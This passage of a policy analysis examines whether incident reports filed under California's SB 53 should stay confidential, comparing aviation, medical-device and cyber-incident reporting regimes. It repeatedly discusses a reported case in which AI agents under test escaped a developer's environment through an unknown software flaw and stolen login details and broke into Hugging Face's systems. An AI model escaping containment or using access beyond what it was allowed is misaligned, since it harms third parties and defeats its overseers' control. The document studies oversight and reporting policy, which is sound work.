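The episode shows that a regulator can hold a large amount of safety information while the people who most need it remain unaware of the danger. It does not show whether publication makes companies report more or less, because the program changed both where reports went and how detailed they were. Staplers also fail often enough for a count to reveal a pattern, but with two AI incidents a year, a description of each would be more useful than the count.

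**Cybersecurity.** Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It requires organizations in sectors such as energy and health care to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The protections go well beyond SB 53's. Federal and state records laws do not apply to the reports, plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence, and regulators generally cannot punish a company using information they obtained only from its report. In return, CISA must publish anonymized observations, findings and recommendations every quarter.

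The federal cyber incident reporting law, CIRCIA, does not yet provide much evidence about whether these protections work, because its reporting duties depend on a final rule that CISA postponed beyond the October 2025 deadline. The law does show that Congress thought secrecy alone was not enough to reassure companies, and wanted the public to receive lessons as well as totals. CISA estimated in 2024 that its rule would cover more than 316,000 organizations, which would make a victim's identity much easier to hide than under SB 53.

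| System | Protection for the person or company reporting | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| NASA aviation reports | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Individual accounts without names |
| FDA device summaries, until 2019 | No routine publication | Very little until the FDA released the data |
| Federal cyber-incident law | Confidentiality and limits on use in court and by regulators | Anonymized findings every quarter |
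| SB 53 incident reports | Exemption from public records requests | Anonymized totals, and possibly more, every year |

None of these systems shows the effect of confidentiality alone. The aviation evidence supports protecting people who report, and the device evidence suggests that the lessons should still be shared with everyone else. SB 53 gives companies weaker protection than the aviation and cybersecurity systems do, and it guarantees the public less information than either.

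### What secrecy protects

The argument that secrecy encourages candor rests partly on companies' fear of lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal exposure.

Under SB 53, the argument that confidentiality improves reporting is mostly about the quality of reports, because companies must already file them. The exemption does little about the legal exposure that worries companies most. The Attorney General can still investigate, and a plaintiff may obtain the underlying facts from the developer through discovery. The IAPS paper therefore proposes liability safe harbors, which would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. A legislature could adopt these without making every report secret.

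Candor would matter more if California required companies to report near misses. Outsiders eventually hear about many disasters, but the developer may be the only one who knows about an escape that it stops in time. A company that feared publicity could describe such an event as an ordinary software fault, and OES would have little chance of finding out.

The case for secrecy is strongest while a weakness can still be exploited. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product that many other companies run. If OES had published the details before the manufacturer fixed the flaw, criminals could have used them against the product's other customers. The agents had also used other organizations' exposed login details, which those organizations needed time to change.

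Officials may also need secrecy while they respond to a live incident. If someone has stolen a model, publishing what investigators know could help the thief evade them. An early account is also likely to contain mistakes. When Hugging Face first disclosed its breach, it could not identify the model responsible.

These last two reasons weaken with time, so they justify a delay much better than they justify the permanent exemption in SB 53.

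### What disclosure would add

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, companies repeat one another's mistakes when they have no shared record of failures, and aviation owes much of its safety record to studying past accidents. The TWA crash shows what can happen when a company learns a lesson that its competitors do not.

SB 53 does little to spread such lessons. The act lets OES share incident reports within government, but it does not mention sharing them with other developers or with victims. If OES had received a report that a developer's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the act would not have required it to tell Hugging Face.

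Publication also lets many people check a developer's account, including specialists the state does not employ, and they can notice what the developer has missed or played down. OpenAI's technical report let readers connect the breach to the agents' behavior in May and early July and ask why the company had not stopped the tests sooner. OES staff might have asked the same question, but only if the report they received mentioned the earlier events.

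The voluntary disclosures were useful but limited. According to GovAI, the investigations that followed some incidents produced concrete lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, so its disclosure is weak evidence of what a company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

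The democratic argument is that voters and legislators need to know how the technology is failing in order to decide how to regulate it. The Legislature accepted part of this argument in SB 53's findings, which call for legislation to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems.

The Hugging Face breach could influence policy because it was public. Within about two months, OpenAI had asked for a stronger law, GovAI had published its recommendations and Newsom had ordered state agencies to propose changes. If the breach had been made public only as one more incident in a yearly total, there would have been much less pressure to act.

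### Designs between secrecy and publication

Legislators have several options between publishing each report immediately and keeping it secret forever. These would protect the most sensitive details while giving other people something to learn from.

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | OES publishes the report after a fixed period, without details that are still dangerous | A company may write less if it knows that publication is coming |
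| Prompt public summary | OES publishes a short account of what happened and what others should do | Readers may guess the company |
| Sharing among developers | Companies receive technical warnings in confidence | The public, and companies outside the group, learn little |
| Published investigation with limited legal use | Investigators publish their findings, but plaintiffs cannot use the report as evidence | It costs more, and victims may lose useful evidence |

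Security researchers already delay publishing the details of software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, with some extra time for customers to install the fix. OES could start with a similar delay and extend it if a danger remained. It should have to give a reason for each extension, or temporary secrecy could become permanent by default.

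A prompt summary would have worked well for the Hugging Face breach. Once the manufacturer had repaired the flaw, OES could have published something like this:

> AI agents escaped from a developer's test environment through an unknown flaw in a software storage tool and entered another company's systems. Agents had misused the same tool twice in the previous two months. Developers should investigate any unexpected communication between agents under test and should not rely on a single barrier to isolate them.

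This account would have helped other developers without revealing how to carry out the attack. Many readers would have guessed the company, and a short delay in publication would not have prevented that. Because the industry is so small, a state that wants to publish useful accounts may have to accept that readers will sometimes identify the company involved.

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information privately, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group. It covers flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. How the companies use it is unclear, so outsiders cannot judge whether it prevents repeated mistakes.

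The companies coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) emphasizes getting actionable information to the right people in time. That standard suits urgent technical warnings, which system administrators need more than voters do, but it is a poor way to decide what citizens should know about a company's conduct, especially if the companies decide who the right people are.

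Limiting the use of reports in court is another way to protect candor. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on aviation accidents, but federal law prevents people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would ease some of the companies' fear of liability while keeping the findings public. Plaintiffs could still gather their own evidence.

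*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Confidentiality could vary with the type of report. There is a stronger case for keeping a voluntary report of a near miss confidential than a compulsory report of serious harm, because the company could have chosen not to report the near miss.

The most promising arrangement for SB 53 would combine a confidential technical report, a summary released promptly, and a presumption that more will be released once the danger has passed. OES would keep details that could help an attacker confidential, and other developers would not have to wait a year for a warning. Some companies might write their reports more cautiously, but required fields and a limited safe harbor could counter that better than permanent secrecy does.

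### Proposals to change incident reporting

Most proposals that followed the Hugging Face breach would expand what developers must monitor or report, but would do much less to change who can read the reports.

| Proposal | What developers would have to monitor or report | Effect on confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitor models in training and evaluation for serious security incidents | None proposed |
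| GovAI, September 2026 | Report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Lessons would go to other developers; no clear right for the public to read reports |
| California Government Operations Agency, November 2026 | Report more kinds of safety incident | No change among the recommendations that the Governor highlighted |

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In its August proposal, it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reports that the monitoring would look for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

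That definition fits the breach of Hugging Face, but it probably excludes the earlier warnings. The agents were acting inside OpenAI's own network when they communicated through Artifactory in May and caused the outage in early July. A rule limited to attacks on third parties could therefore exclude incidents that occur while a developer still has time to prevent such an attack.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support new rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert says the rules could hinder competitors and help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favors safe development. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused great cost and delay, and smaller companies might find such costs harder to absorb. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but it does not make monitoring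 a bad idea.

GovAI's near-miss rule would be more likely to catch the earlier warnings. It would also correct the tendency to treat AI incidents mainly as problems with released products. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", and *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* also covers only the period after deployment. But the model that drove most of the Hugging Face breach was available only inside OpenAI.

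GovAI's other recommendations mainly cover steps before and after a report. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and carry out plans to fix their failures. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Governments would pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

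Of the three proposals, GovAI's comes closest to changing SB 53's confidentiality rules. It would ensure that lessons reach the whole industry, which OES does not have to do now. But lessons can be shared with other developers without being published, and a safe harbor limits the consequences of reporting without changing who may read the report. Legislators could adopt all seven recommendations and leave the Public Records Act exemption in place.

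The California proposal began with Newsom's executive order of 18 September. He asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency consulted OES and a group of outside experts, and its recommendations appeared in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

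The Governor's summary of that report calls for expanded incident reporting, verified protocols to contain or shut down dangerous models, and transparency about the risks of AI that designs its own successors. Those measures could give the state much more information, but expanding the reporting duty would not by itself let the public read what developers file.

A wider reporting duty could improve the yearly reports even if the exemption stayed the same. When five companies report two incidents between them, OES can hardly publish a cause or a date without risking the companies' anonymity. It could publish more if there were 40 incidents and near misses spread across those companies, such as how often agents escaped through software flaws, stolen passwords or badly configured networks. It would still need to check whether one company accounted for most of the cases in a category.

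Legislators may take up the subject soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the recommendations after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The first OES report is due January 1. If it contains only a number, legislators will see how little the current law requires the state to tell them, and could specify what the next report must include.
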